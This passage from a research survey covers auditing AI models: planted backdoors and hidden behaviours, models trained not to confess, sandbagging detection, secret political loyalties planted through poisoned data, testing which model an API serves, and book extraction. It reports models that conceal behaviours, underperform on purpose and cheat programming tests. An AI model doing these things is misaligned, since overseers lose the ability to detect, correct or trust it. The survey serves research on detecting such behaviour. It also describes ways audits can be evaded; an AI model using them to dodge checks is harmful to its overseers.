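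The other three networks each had a hidden trigger. When the volume of the treatment target was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, they were trained to let through requests that should have gone to a physicist. About one in 400 evenly spread test requests fell in that range, so 150 random requests would have only about a one-in-three chance of including one. The auditor found one of the three triggers from the weights and a different one from queries.

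Reading the weights was also a poor way to clear a network. When Nusrat and Nusrat did not force it to answer, Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks. The rules the networks had to follow were exact enough to write as a program, and comparing each network with that program was much simpler and worked better. On about 400,000 requests, the comparison separated every flawed network from every healthy one in under a second. Nobody has a comparable program for a language model, since it would have to give the correct reply to every prompt.

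### Language models with hidden habits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests for language models. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

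Sheshadri and colleagues also trained every version not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger form of training. They report that models given the stronger form confessed in only about 1 or 2 per cent of replies to test questions, so an auditor had to notice the behaviour itself.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, including by writing system prompts and holding long conversations. The researchers gave it one additional tool at a time and ran each combination 16 times on every target model. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

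| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with automatically generated inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated inputs | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with automatically generated inputs | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
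| Changing the activations to make replies more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the weights. They relied on a second language model, which wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, sent them to the target and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components with readable labels, and activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent on targets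 that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than agents that could only chat.

In some cases these tools made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. An agent with chat alone identified this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, and with an activation oracle in 14, but with two of the black-box tools with generated inputs it succeeded in 15. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. When the target wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue let the agent identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the target had been trained.

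### "Black-box" tools that a hosted API may not allow

A customer of a hosted model may be unable to reproduce the best result in AuditBench. A chat API normally accepts a system prompt and messages, and its software adds markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Raw text completion omits these markers. To make the model write the user's side, an auditor must end the input with a marker that opens the user's turn. The third method requires the provider to let the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply.

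All three methods count as black-box access, but a hosted API may offer none of them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe ordinary chat as similar to what most APIs provide, so for an outsider using such an API, 35.5 per cent is a better guide than 58.0 per cent. A provider could give auditors these extra input formats without revealing the weights.

AuditBench also does not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in an ordinary model, a question that real auditors face. Every target had a planted behaviour, and every run ended with ten guesses.

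### Evidence that agents failed to use

An agent with white-box tools can ignore them and just chat with the model, so extra access should never make it less successful if it uses its time well. When success rates fell, it was because of how the agent worked. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence did little to help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

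Part of the explanation is that agents did not use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. Other agents followed false leads. Agents that read Petri's results asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them, and often asked about ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. When agents changed a target's activations to make it more honest, the target often admitted to faults it did not have.

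Agents also had trouble interpreting the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed components related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed to the right subject. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

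AuditBench therefore measures what one small model from 2025 could do with a few ways of reading the weights, not how much information the weights contain. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools.

Access to weights can also reveal a problem that standard queries miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test for bias that changes a language model's activations directly, and reports that it often found substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little. A different set of black-box tests then confirmed that the bias was real, so it could also be detected without the weights.

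### Models that hide what they can do

Auditors sometimes need to know whether a model is sandbagging, or performing below its true ability. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous skills could seem safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether human experts could detect sandbagging.

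One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were honest, but two of those had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives. A second team, which had the weights throughout, had to decide which models were underperforming. The experiment therefore compares auditors who could train the models further with auditors who could not, rather than white-box with black-box access.

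In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring activations for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar, one of the two that underperformed, fit for deployment.

The auditors underestimated a measurement for deception taken from the activations. It gave high scores for Cedar across many tests, but they did not trust it enough to rely on it, and it had also reacted to double negatives in an honest model. They also misjudged a small honest model that had been padded with layers that did nothing, so that it appeared much larger. They expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes as a sign that it was holding back.

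In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They took one correct solution to a test question, trained a model on it repeatedly, and measured how much its score rose on the whole test. One example can teach a model very little about a subject, so a large rise suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's score rose sharply on several tests, and the auditors correctly identified it as underperforming. They also became less suspicious of one honest model but less sure about the other underperforming model, Oak, which brought their total to two correct out of five.

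The auditors ran out of time before using this method on the cybersecurity test where Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. A single example restored full performance in both underperforming models.

A rise in the score does not prove that a model was hiding something. After the same training, one honest model gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the known honest model that the auditors used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the example. The size of the rise can also mislead, as Oak's 35-point gain was much larger than the 13 points it gained from the password.

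Training on a correct example therefore shows what a model can do more reliably than it shows that the model was concealing an ability. Knowing what the model can do may be enough for a safety test. An auditor would not need a copy of the weights, since the provider could run the training on its own computers and return the scores, but the auditor would have to trust the provider to do this honestly.

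The game cannot give a reliable success rate because it had only five models and one team of auditors. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models which underperform for reasons other than a password may not respond to training as readily.

### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a rarer behaviour. They produced language models of three sizes that secretly favoured one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them about 70 per cent of the time. They did so in at most one conversation in 40 when the user's views did not meet this condition, and in at most one in 100 when a different politician was involved.

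The researchers tested five static methods, which use a fixed set of prompts and do not adapt to the replies. The simplest was to ask the model directly about its loyalties. Each method used ten prompts, three times each, on every model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the tests for auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
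| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that triggers the behaviour, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

At a fifth level the auditor knew both and only had to check whether the loyalty was there. Even this was difficult, because in longer automated conversations the trained models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent of cases before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor therefore needs to compare the results with those for other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the static methods on the medium-sized model, they recorded the behaviour in 18 per cent of replies for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for four others.

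The zeros in the table come from 30 replies per model and method. By the 3/n rule, each zero is compatible with a true rate of up to one in ten, even on prompts of the same kind.

Lamerton and Roger did not test any white-box method, so their results do not show whether the weights would have helped. They did test what an auditor could learn from the training data. They mixed the examples that taught the loyalty, which they call poisoned, into ordinary conversations at three levels of dilution. They took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of conversations rated 5 that were poisoned.

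| Poisoned share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

By comparison, the static black-box methods detected the loyalty in at most 3.3 per cent of replies from models trained on these mixtures, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. Anyone who read the flagged conversations would have found the politician's name and examples of the behaviour.

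The counts are small, but they show why dilution makes screening harder. In each sample, the monitor also gave two harmless conversations the top rating, so the number of false alarms stayed the same while the number of poisoned examples fell. Across the three samples, it flagged nine of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations expected, or about 40 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. At those rates, in a set of 100,000 conversations with 100 poisoned ones, it would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 harmless ones. An investigator could still find the loyalty, but would have to read through many harmless conversations to do so.

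Screening also depends on the poisoned examples looking suspicious. Lamerton and Roger cite other research suggesting that attackers may be able to avoid making them look that way.

### Why the results differ

The clinical experiments suggest that auditors don't need weights, but the experiments on language models suggest that queries often fail. These findings are compatible because the auditors faced very different search problems.

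The size of the input space is probably the most important difference. An auditor can try nearly every combination of a few yes-or-no facts, but must guess which of the many possible prompts to a language model are worth trying. Activations, training data or a tip about what to look for can help by narrowing the guess. But no experiment has changed only the size of the input space, so this explanation rests on comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

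There is more direct evidence that flaws with rare triggers are harder to find. The radiotherapy experiment used the same networks and auditor throughout, and the auditor found every flaw that affected many requests but only one in three of those limited to a narrow window. Similarly, in AuditBench, ordinary chat was enough to identify flattery but rarely revealed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. The undetectable backdoors described earlier are the extreme case of such flaws.

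Training a model to conceal its behaviour also affects how much white-box tools help. Among the AuditBench models that had learned from documents, the tools raised the agent's success rate by 6.7 percentage points after the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 points after the stronger training. The planted behaviours were the same in both groups. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* that both black-box and white-box methods can be fooled.

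An instruction to conceal something may be in a model's prompt rather than its weights. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect from a model's short stories whether it was hiding knowledge of an unrelated subject. The classifiers were right about 98 per cent of the time when the model had been trained to hide the knowledge, but 63 per cent of the time when it was only following an instruction in its prompt. For prompted models with 70 billion or more weights, they did no better than chance. Someone with the weights can run such a model without the hidden instruction, and an outsider who obtains the system prompt can read the instruction there.

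### Planted and natural behaviours

In Ashok and colleagues' experiment, training the models to hide knowledge also made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. The classifiers may have scored 98 per cent by detecting this damage rather than the concealment. Side effects of training may also make other planted behaviours easy or hard to find.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests this by using several training methods to plant the same behaviour in models. It reports that activation oracles were much better at revealing the behaviour after some methods than after others, even when the behaviour was equally strong. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models. They found that one white-box technique, which translates activations into likely next words, worked better on models whose general abilities had suffered less from the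 training. Experiments on damaged models could therefore underestimate what auditors can learn from weights.

The experiments could also overstate how much access to the weights helps. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a single narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model in a fairly interpretable way. A habit that develops gradually from many sources during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the weights and be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise treats it as an open question whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

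## Tests of which model an API is serving

In the experiments with planted behaviours, the auditors could be sure that the replies came from the model under investigation. Customers of a hosted model cannot be sure of this, because they are told only the model's name. The provider can save money by answering some or all requests with a smaller model, an older release or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A reseller that passes requests on to another company's model can do the same.

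Researchers test whether an API is serving the advertised model by comparing its replies with those of a trusted reference. If the model's weights are public, as with Meta's Llama models, the tester can run a genuine copy as the reference. If the model is proprietary, a reseller's customer can compare the reseller's replies with those of the official API. A customer who doubts the official API can only compare its current replies with its earlier ones.

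### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to the reference. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that both give every possible reply y to a prompt x with the same probability:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for the prompts x in the test

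Here P is the reference and Q is the endpoint. Because replies are random, two samples from one model also differ, so the tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the endpoint's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

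The similarity of two replies is the share of positions at which they have the same token. For example, the reference might answer a prompt with "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", and the endpoint with "a cat ran off" and "a cat ran away". Two replies from the same source agree on three of the four words, but replies from different sources agree on only one. The MMD is therefore 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

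The tester then shuffles the four replies into two new pairs and repeats the calculation. Pairing "the cat sat down" with "a cat ran off" gives −0.5. If all the replies came from one model, the true grouping would be no more likely than a shuffled one to give a large MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffled groupings whose MMD is at least as large as that of the true grouping. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen limit, often 0.05. That limit is also the false-alarm rate. Four replies can form only three different groupings, so a real test needs far more replies.

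With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. An endpoint passed if it matched Meta's weights at either of two common levels of precision, and 11 of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but the test could not show whether the cause was another model, a changed setting or a mistake.

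### Ranking each reply

If a customer sends the same prompt ten times, a dishonest provider might notice and answer with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that needs only one reply to each prompt and works with ordinary user requests. It has the same null hypothesis as the two-sample test, and it also needs a local copy of the model.

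For each prompt, the tester generates 100 replies with the local copy. Every reply, including the endpoint's, gets a score for how unlikely its tokens are under the genuine model. The endpoint's reply then gets a rank:

r = (number of reference replies with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of the 100 reference replies score lower and none score the same, r is 0.62. When the endpoint runs the genuine model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Across 100 prompts, about ten ranks should be above 0.9. If 30 are, the endpoint often writes text that would be unusual for the genuine model. A standard statistical test measures how uneven the ranks are and gives a p-value, with a threshold of 0.05. An audit takes 100 requests to the endpoint and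 10,000 local replies.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power as the share of requests sent to a substitute rose from 0 to 100%, then averaged the results. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider secretly added a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 for copies quantised to 4 bits. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.049, no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the test could not distinguish these copies from the originals.

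On live services, the rank test and the MMD test both flagged the Llama endpoints of two companies, Nebius and Novita, in at least 94 per cent of trials. The MMD test also flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial, but the rank test flagged it in only 19 per cent. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in only 21 per cent of trials.

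### Honest differences between providers

Honest providers also differ in their settings, hardware and software. They choose a temperature, a number that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Some penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt. Different chips and software libraries round numbers differently, and a tiny change in a probability can change which token is chosen and therefore the rest of the reply. When Zhu and colleagues moved the same Llama weights from one Nvidia chip to another, their test flagged the model in 9.4 per cent of trials, almost twice the intended rate.

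There is therefore no single correct distribution to compare an endpoint with. The null hypothesis becomes composite, which means that it covers a whole set of possibilities:

for some configuration c in the set C, the named model running under c produced the replies

The tester has to decide which configurations belong in C, and so which changes a provider may make without being accused of substitution. A larger set causes fewer false alarms but can hide more substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) recalibrated the MMD and rank tests to allow for 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that answered 10 per cent of them with another model.

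Their own test relies on the fact that a change of settings affects all the replies, whereas occasional substitution produces a few odd ones. It uses surprisal, which is a token's log probability under the named model with the sign reversed. Each reply gets a score:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Suppose a tester sends 200 requests to an endpoint advertised as running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. One reply has a total surprisal of 48. The genuine model would average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, so the reply's z-score is 3.6. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the tester assumed, most of the 200 z-scores will be too high. The tester therefore tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, keeps the one at which the z-scores add up to nearly zero, and counts the replies whose z-scores are still above 3.

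The tester sets the limit for this count by running the genuine model under each configuration in C, finding the count that 95 per cent of honest batches do not exceed, and taking the largest of these counts. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7. If the provider answered 20 of the 200 requests with another model, and seven of those replies and two genuine ones scored above 3, the count would be 9 and the endpoint would fail. If only four of the 20 scored above 3, along with the same two genuine replies, the count would be 6 and the endpoint would pass.

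Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints for Qwen and Gemma models. They classed these endpoints as honest based on what the providers advertised and on whether the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. No endpoint failed more than 6.9 per cent of its audits. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 and also needed two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives the probability of detecting a provider that secretly answers 10 per cent of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with another model.

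| Substitute | Short replies, 200 requests | Short replies, 400 requests | Long replies, 200 requests | Long replies, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
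| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are the same model on different platforms, so how a company serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it chooses. The mixed batches combined real replies from substitutes with replies that Mei and colleagues generated at default settings, so a cheating provider with unusual settings could be easier or harder to catch.

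A failed audit is much stronger evidence than a passed one. With 200 short replies, the honest Qwen endpoint with the highest failure rate failed 3.5 per cent of audits, while a provider using the substitute in the first row would fail 33 per cent. A failure is therefore about nine times as likely from the cheating provider. But that provider would still pass two audits in three, so a single pass is only weak evidence of honesty.

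The result also depends on the choice of configurations. When C left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits.

### Using the official API as the reference

Nobody outside the company can calculate surprisal for a proprietary model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It keeps only the questions to which the official API gives the same answer under different prompts and settings. Many of these answers are wrong, which is useful because another model is unlikely to give the same wrong answers. The test also deals with the composite null hypothesis, because honest variation mostly leaves these answers unchanged.

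The test for Claude Opus 4.6 uses 681 questions. When the official model was asked them again, 4.3 per cent of its answers differed from the stored ones. Because sampling error could make that figure too low, the test uses its 99 per cent upper confidence bound, about 6.4 per cent. The null hypothesis is that the tested endpoint's mismatch rate is no higher than this bound. With 681 questions, an endpoint fails if roughly 8 per cent or more of its answers differ from the stored ones.

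Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced by another in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 44 comparisons of a model with itself, 16 in the original set and 28 later. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent. Fang and colleagues also ran 30 trials in which they gave genuine models role instructions, retrieved documents or different temperatures. Their test raised no false alarms in these trials, whereas the MMD test raised 29. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

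Partial substitution is harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, the test reached 95 per cent power once cheap substitutes answered 15 to 34 per cent of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes of a similar class had to answer 22 to 55 per cent.

### Audits of resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer proprietary models at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, and tested eight models at three of them. They used LLMmap, a tool for detecting a model's fingerprint, which is a pattern in its output that helps to identify it. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers.

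| Field audit | Endpoints tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models at nine hosting companies, 2024 (MMD test) | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| Proprietary and DeepSeek models at three resellers, 2025 (LLMmap) | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| Six models on six reseller platforms, 2026 (obscure facts) | 28 | 7 | 25% |

The researchers did not choose the companies at random, so these shares do not describe the whole market. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that would be far cheaper to run. But one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5. A reseller would gain nothing by serving the more expensive model, so these two failures may be errors by the fingerprinting tool. When Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly failed those serving the advertised model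 3 per cent of the time, but that trial covered only three of the eight models.

An API that passes a fingerprint test may still perform worse than the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three resellers, but it scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions there and 84 per cent on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model but had it do little or no reasoning before answering.

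In the third audit by Fang and colleagues, six of the seven failures involved Claude models, and two of those six were close to the threshold. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Substitution would explain this well, although a platform might also use different prompts or settings for its cheaper version.

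### Conversations that change hands

A reseller can also switch models partway through a conversation. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole history with every message. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, calculates that a reseller who switches from the genuine model to a cheaper one after four turns of an eight-turn conversation would save 52 to 61 per cent of the bill.

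This also makes the substitute harder to recognise, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up its style. A classifier distinguished DeepSeek from Claude Sonnet in 97 per cent of replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72 per cent when it had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, detection fell from 87 to 54 per cent. To check that style was the cause, Tian used language models to rewrite the earlier turns in the style of a third model, and the substitute's replies moved towards that model.

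Long conversations can also cause a test to reject an API that is serving the correct model. When Tian asked Gemma 3 27B for a random digit, it answered 3 in 94 per cent of new conversations, but in 77 per cent of long ones it answered 7. When the reference samples came from new conversations, the MMD test rejected the genuine model in long conversations at least 55 per cent of the time for each of the nine models Tian tried.

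Tian's solution is to send the same conversation history to the official API four times, then rank the suspect API's reply among the four official ones. A genuine reply will come last one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence and the test combines the ranks from several turns. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, after four turns the test flagged 5.6 per cent of conversations with the genuine model and 81 per cent of those with a substitute. The four turns took 16 official requests, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

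The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. This is only weak evidence that the official model had changed, because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would reject three or more of 24 by chance about one time in nine.

### Names and metadata

What a model says its name is is almost worthless as evidence of which model an API is serving. DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of Tian's new conversations, and a suitable system prompt made every substitute model claim to be the genuine one.

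Replies from an API also come with metadata, such as a model identifier, a token count and the response time. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more than twice as much at a reseller as on the official API in 35 per cent of their comparisons. This could mean the reseller was switching between models, but repeated attempts to reach the official API would also make response times vary more.

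Metadata can identify a model more directly than behaviour can, but a reseller can change it before passing it on. An identifier that matches the advertised name is therefore weak evidence, because honest and dishonest resellers would both send it. A mismatch is much stronger evidence, because a dishonest reseller would want to remove it. Behavioural tests cost more to run and give only probabilities, but faking a better model's behaviour is much harder than editing an identifier.

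### Are software tests reliable enough?

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests of this kind are fundamentally unreliable, and recommend secure hardware instead. They object that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that tests on log probabilities fail because production systems do not return exactly the same numbers each time.

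The tests from 2026 largely overcome the objection about cost, since an audit now takes a few hundred requests and less than a dollar. They also detect many substitutions of a clearly different model, even when it handles only a tenth of the requests. When the substitute handles a twentieth, detection rates vary much more. With 200 short replies, API-TAIL had a 76 per cent chance of detecting DeepSeek in place of Qwen, but only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting the previous Qwen release.

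The objection about subtle substitution still stands. API-TAIL counts 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the Qwen model as legitimate, so a customer who has paid for full precision cannot use the test to check that the provider is delivering it. The newer tests are more dependable partly because they check only whether a different model is answering, which is easier than checking whether the replies have exactly the right distribution.

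Providers may also try to cheat the test. Tian showed that a simple classifier could recognise 98 per cent of several common types of test question, which would let a reseller send those questions to the genuine model. The classifier did not recognise questions about obscure facts until it had seen an example, after which it recognised 40 per cent of them. Tests that use ordinary requests avoid this problem, but a reseller who knows how a test scores replies can generate several and return the one most likely to pass. Choosing the best of eight replies reduced the detection rate of Tian's test from 90 to 78 per cent.

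### Detecting changes in an official API

The same methods can show whether an API has changed over time. The tester saves a set of replies, sends the same prompts again later, and compares the new replies with the saved ones. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the MMD test had more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting that a Llama model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

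Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor an API by requesting a single token of output and comparing the average log probability of each token over time. They report that this can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousand times less than earlier methods. Averaging partly answers Cai and colleagues, because it allows for log probabilities that vary slightly between requests. However, the method only works on APIs that still return log probabilities.

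Frequent monitoring needs a stricter limit on the false-alarm rate than a single test does. A tester who checks an unchanged API every day for a month, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating a failed test on new replies rules out most false alarms with little extra work.

Comparing an API's old and new replies can show that something changed, but not which model the API was serving before or after. The change may be in the weights, the system prompt or the software that runs the model. If the provider has served something other than the named model from the start, the old and new replies will match and the comparison will not detect the substitution. The provider of a proprietary model also decides what the model's name refers to, so an outsider can show that a change broke a promise only if the provider had committed to a fixed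 version.

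## Inferring training data from a model's outputs

A provider can search its training records for a particular book or website, but outsiders have to look for traces of the text in the model's outputs. Such traces can show that the text was in the training data. Their absence is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can reproduce only a small part of its training data word for word.

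Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model can continue passages from its training data. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on. The model produced the next 50 tokens correctly for only 0.74 per cent of the passages. A failure to continue a passage is therefore about 99 per cent likely if the passage was in the training data and almost 100 per cent likely if it was not, so a failure hardly changes the odds that the model trained on the passage.

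### Why long verbatim output is strong evidence

A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output text that it has memorised. The probability that a model outputs a particular continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ given y₁) × … × P(yₙ given all earlier tokens)

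Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before concluding that a model has memorised a text (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Short matches can occur by chance. Suppose a model has never seen a certain novel but still gives each correct next token a probability of one half, which is generous. It would output the next five tokens correctly one time in 32, but the next 50 only about one time in a million billion. A model that had memorised the novel and gave each correct token a probability of 99 per cent would output all 50 about 60 per cent of the time.

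The text must also be hard to guess. Almost any model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, express this as a rough limit on the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible outputs

If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and the passage is one of a trillion equally plausible continuations, the chance that the model produces it by coincidence is at most one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real prompt, but their number grows very quickly with the length of the passage.

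Cooper and colleagues checked the effect of length by repeating their test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after OLMo's training data ended.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-alarm rate from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A ten-token match is only about four times as likely for a passage from the training data as for a new one. For a 50-token match, the ratio is at least 18. It is probably much higher, because the only supposedly new passage that the model reproduced at that length turned out to be in its training data.

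### Books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short passage from the start of each book, usually a sentence or two, and every later word came from the model. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

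| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also output more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other attempts across the four models recovered a tenth of the book or less. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues started again from later chapters to test whether it had memorised more than the first attempt revealed. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, but not about whether the rest of the book is in its weights.

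A novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, served as a control. None of the models continued it. GPT-4.1 also produced text that did not match *A Game of Thrones* but had the right characters and a similar plot. Such text is much weaker evidence of training on the book, because a model can learn the plot from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

### Other explanations for a match

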